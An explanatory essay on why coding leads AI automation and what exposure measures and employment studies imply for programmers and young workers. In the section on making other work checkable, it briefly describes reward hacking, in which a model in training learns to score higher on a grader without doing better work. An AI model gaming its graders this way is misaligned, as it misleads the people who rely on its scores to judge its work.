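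Coding also helps AI companies build their next models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. The exact percentage is uncertain because Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, but a rise from under 1% is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

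Besides meeting business demand, better coding models help AI companies speed up AI research. A better model for contracts does little for that research, so the companies have a reason to keep prioritizing coding even if finance or law becomes equally profitable.

### Could other work catch up?

One way to help other work catch up with coding is to make it easier to check. For example, a company can write a list of criteria for a legal memo, such as whether it cites the right statute and mentions the filing deadline, and have a second model mark the memo on each one. The list then serves the same purpose as a test suite for code. Like a test suite, it can also let bad work pass, for example if twenty easy points about format outweigh the one about whether the advice is right.

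The grader is another weakness, because a model in training can learn to score higher without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned graders for this reason when it trained its reasoning model. The company instead checked mathematics with fixed rules, and code with a compiler and test cases.

Experts don't always agree on what good work is. In GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI published in September 2025, human experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. Both kinds of grading are far less consistent than a good set of software tests.

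Models can improve quickly even at work that is hard to check reliably. When GDPval came out, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 71% for a new model. The progress may come from skills learned on code that carry over to other work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, told Kahn that Codex's core training covers abilities such as following instructions and making sense of large amounts of data, which are just as useful outside software.

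Agents can also do office work by writing code. Sottiaux's examples include analyzing spreadsheets and building a financial model from figures scattered across documents. This gives office work some of coding's advantages, since the agent can check whether its program runs and whether the totals match the accounts. It can't check this way whether a sales forecast is sensible, so a person still has to judge that. If other professions catch up mainly this way, agents will write a lot of code to do work other than software development, and some measures of coding's share could stay high even as software development makes up less of the work.

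## What does each view imply for jobs, and what has happened to programmers?

The job market for programmers shows what other office workers should expect if programmers simply took up AI early, but it may be a poor guide to other jobs if coding suits AI unusually well. Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from lists of tasks rather than from programmers' experience.

### Theoretical exposure

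The usual starting point is *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), which rates O*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task scores 1 if the model alone could achieve this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks. For example, a job made up of ten tasks that take equal time has an exposure of 60% if four tasks score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0.

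This is an estimate of how much of a job AI could speed up, not of how many jobs will disappear. It also ignores obstacles to using AI. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, which has the top rating even though the company had never observed Claude doing it. Similar forecasts have a poor record. One well-known estimate was that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had kept growing.

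On this measure, exposure is 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative occupations. Theoretical exposure therefore gives almost no reason to expect more change in programming than in clerical work.

### Exposure measured from use

Two newer measures are based on what people do with AI. For the first, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft studied 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. (Their paper is called *Working with AI*, as is Anthropic's interview study.) They separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a dishwasher, for example, the user is trying to repair it and the AI is explaining how. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's actions had no work activity in common.

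The Microsoft team matched both sides of each conversation to 332 broad work activities that many occupations share. An occupation's score is the sum, over its activities, of

*w* × *c* × *s*,

where *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation, *c* is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, and *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of use count as zero. The team calculated one score from user goals and one from AI actions, then averaged them.

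Suppose half of a job is writing and the other half is lifting boxes. Lifting adds nothing to the score, so if the AI completes 90% of writing requests and shows enough scope in 60%, the job scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. Once use of AI for an activity passes the threshold, further use doesn't raise the score, so the measure indicates where AI is useful, and a large coding share can't push programmers up the ranking.

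Translators, writers, mathematicians, and sales and customer service representatives were among the highest-scoring occupations. Computer occupations averaged 0.29, slightly below retail sales workers at 0.30 and well below media and communication workers at 0.38. The scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the older ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which therefore account for about half of the variation in the scores (0.73² = 0.53). Some agreement is to be expected because both methods give higher scores to jobs that consist largely of handling information.

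The Copilot data also give some support to the early-adopter view. Over the nine months, the number of goals that made up three quarters of use rose from 20 to 28. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users probably caused this, because another study of the same product found that individual users narrowed their range of tasks over time. But the data predate modern coding agents, so they can't show how much agents have changed programming.

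Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, gives programmers a much larger lead. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use alongside a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. In data up to late 2025, computer and mathematical occupations had an observed exposure of 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers were at 67%, and 30% of US workers had zero exposure.

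Programmers may rank so high partly because Claude is especially popular for coding. If an insurer handles its claims with another company's model, the ranking doesn't include that work.

Still, observed exposure matches official job forecasts slightly better than theoretical exposure does. For each additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects jobs for computer programmers to fall by 6%. But the Bureau counts software developers, a much larger group, separately and expects their numbers to grow.

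### Two forecasts

Anthropic's figures allow a rough forecast from each view. In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is about 35% of theoretical exposure (33/94). If other workers are simply behind, office and administrative work should in time reach the same ratio, or about 32% observed exposure (35% of 90%). Theoretical exposure would then be a good guide to which jobs will eventually change.

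If coding's lead is structural, other work will level off at a lower ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that office work reaches only half of software's ratio. Its observed exposure would then stop rising at about 16%, and anyone extrapolating from programmers would predict twice the actual change.

Neither forecast directly implies job losses, because cheaper work can increase demand. If AI lets each worker produce 50% more and customers buy 50% more, employment stays the same. If customers buy only 10% more, employment falls by 27% (1.1/1.5 = 0.73). Companies might want much more software if it were cheaper, but they need only one set of annual accounts. Accountants could therefore lose more jobs than programmers even if AI changed both kinds of work equally. Tomlinson and colleagues cite cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers rose anyway, because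 branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

Claude users don't expect other occupations to catch up with programming within a year. Anthropic asked users in a spring 2026 survey what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share it could do in 12 months. Almost six in ten chose a higher range for next year. People in more exposed occupations gave higher answers for today, but they expected about the same increase as everyone else. A software engineer and a construction manager, for instance, expected roughly equal progress in their own jobs.

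If these expectations are right, the gap between occupations will stay about the same size for now. But people already in the top of the survey's five answer bands couldn't choose a higher one, which may have hidden faster expected progress in the most exposed jobs.

Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. About themselves, 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the usual yearly rate of job loss in the United States. But more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security, perhaps because enthusiasts delegate more.

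### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some evidence suggests that junior workers are having a harder time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, uses a slightly different measure, by which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

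Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. The 19% gap combines both changes (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers' jobs in the more exposed occupations disappeared. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

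Young software developers did especially badly. Sivan, citing the study's first version, reports that US employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. If AI is the cause, its effects have already spread beyond programming, as the early-adopter view predicts. If something else affected all these occupations at once, the gap isn't evidence for either view.

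Other data give a mixed picture:

- Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, although its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14% compared with 2022, which was barely statistically significant.
- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.
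- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

These findings can all be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but earns less. An average over all graduates can also hide losses in a few majors.

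In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a second wave of Danish data with the same result for earnings, even though almost everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them. This is good evidence against large early effects on people who already have jobs, but weaker evidence about new entrants, because people who haven't been hired have no earnings or hours to compare.

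### Is AI the cause?

Frank and colleagues argue that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI, including computer and mathematical ones, began rising too early for AI to be the main cause. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and then leveled off instead of rising faster. GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can't explain a similar rise in office administration.

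At least three other causes are possible. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling sharply. From the 2022 tax year, US firms also had to spread their deductions for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Previously, a startup with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developer salaries would have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, leaving it with at least $800,000 of taxable profit and no revenue left to pay the tax.

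Interest rates have the best statistical support of the three. Exposed occupations seem to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when Frank and colleagues leave rates out of their model, but the extra effect is no longer significant when they let rates affect exposed occupations differently. They offer the tax rule only as a hypothesis. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it gave firms little reason to hire fewer clerks, and the gap for young workers kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025.

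Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates peaked. They also argue that the end of a pandemic boom doesn't fully explain the gap, because young workers in AI-exposed jobs were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. They accept that some of the gap predates the widespread use of generative AI, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

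Frank and colleagues think the effect of education points to a weak market for new graduates in general. They also cite New York Fed researchers, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen faster.

The dispute is partly about different years. Frank and colleagues' insurance records end in October 2025, and their data on graduates' first jobs end in December 2024, before most firms had capable agents. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring probably explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023, but they less convincingly explain a gap that grew by four points between July 2025 and June 2026. AI may well have contributed to that growth, though nobody has established how much.

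Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better test than comparing exposed and unexposed occupations. One such study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, found that junior employment at firms that advertised generative AI roles began to fall relative to other firms in 2023. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment across all the firms in that study had begun to flatten relative to senior employment by mid-2022.

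National averages may hide local effects on programmers. In California and Washington, two centers of the software industry, the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there, but these states are also where a correction after heavy technology hiring would show up most.

### Anthropic's own staff

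Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff use AI so heavily. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese press account of the company's October 2026 staff study, junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff. In an internal April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI.

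But the company had also tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff tripled too, every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, would have become 300, 42 of them junior. The number of junior employees would have doubled even as their share fell by a third. At a firm that isn't growing, the same change in hiring would reduce the number of junior jobs.

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is the bottleneck on what agents can produce, and that hiring managers increasingly favor autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports from the study, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

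The time agents spend waiting may matter less than it seems. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company could reasonably start more agents than its staff can supervise at once. The shortage of attention is better evidence that people still have to choose the work and judge the results, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff.

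In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", and predicts that this trend will hit the wider economy hard. His prediction assumes that other work will change in the same way as software work. There is some support for this at Anthropic, which has used agents and outsourcing to avoid adding as many administrative support staff as a growing firm normally would.

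Other companies that use Claude have changed in the same direction, but less drastically. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of them and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies chose to adopt AI, so they probably aren't typical. In July 2026, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. The latest unemployment rate at the time was 4.2% (Fortune, 2026), but a slowdown in hiring that falls mostly on people in their early twenties could easily be too small to show up in that figure.
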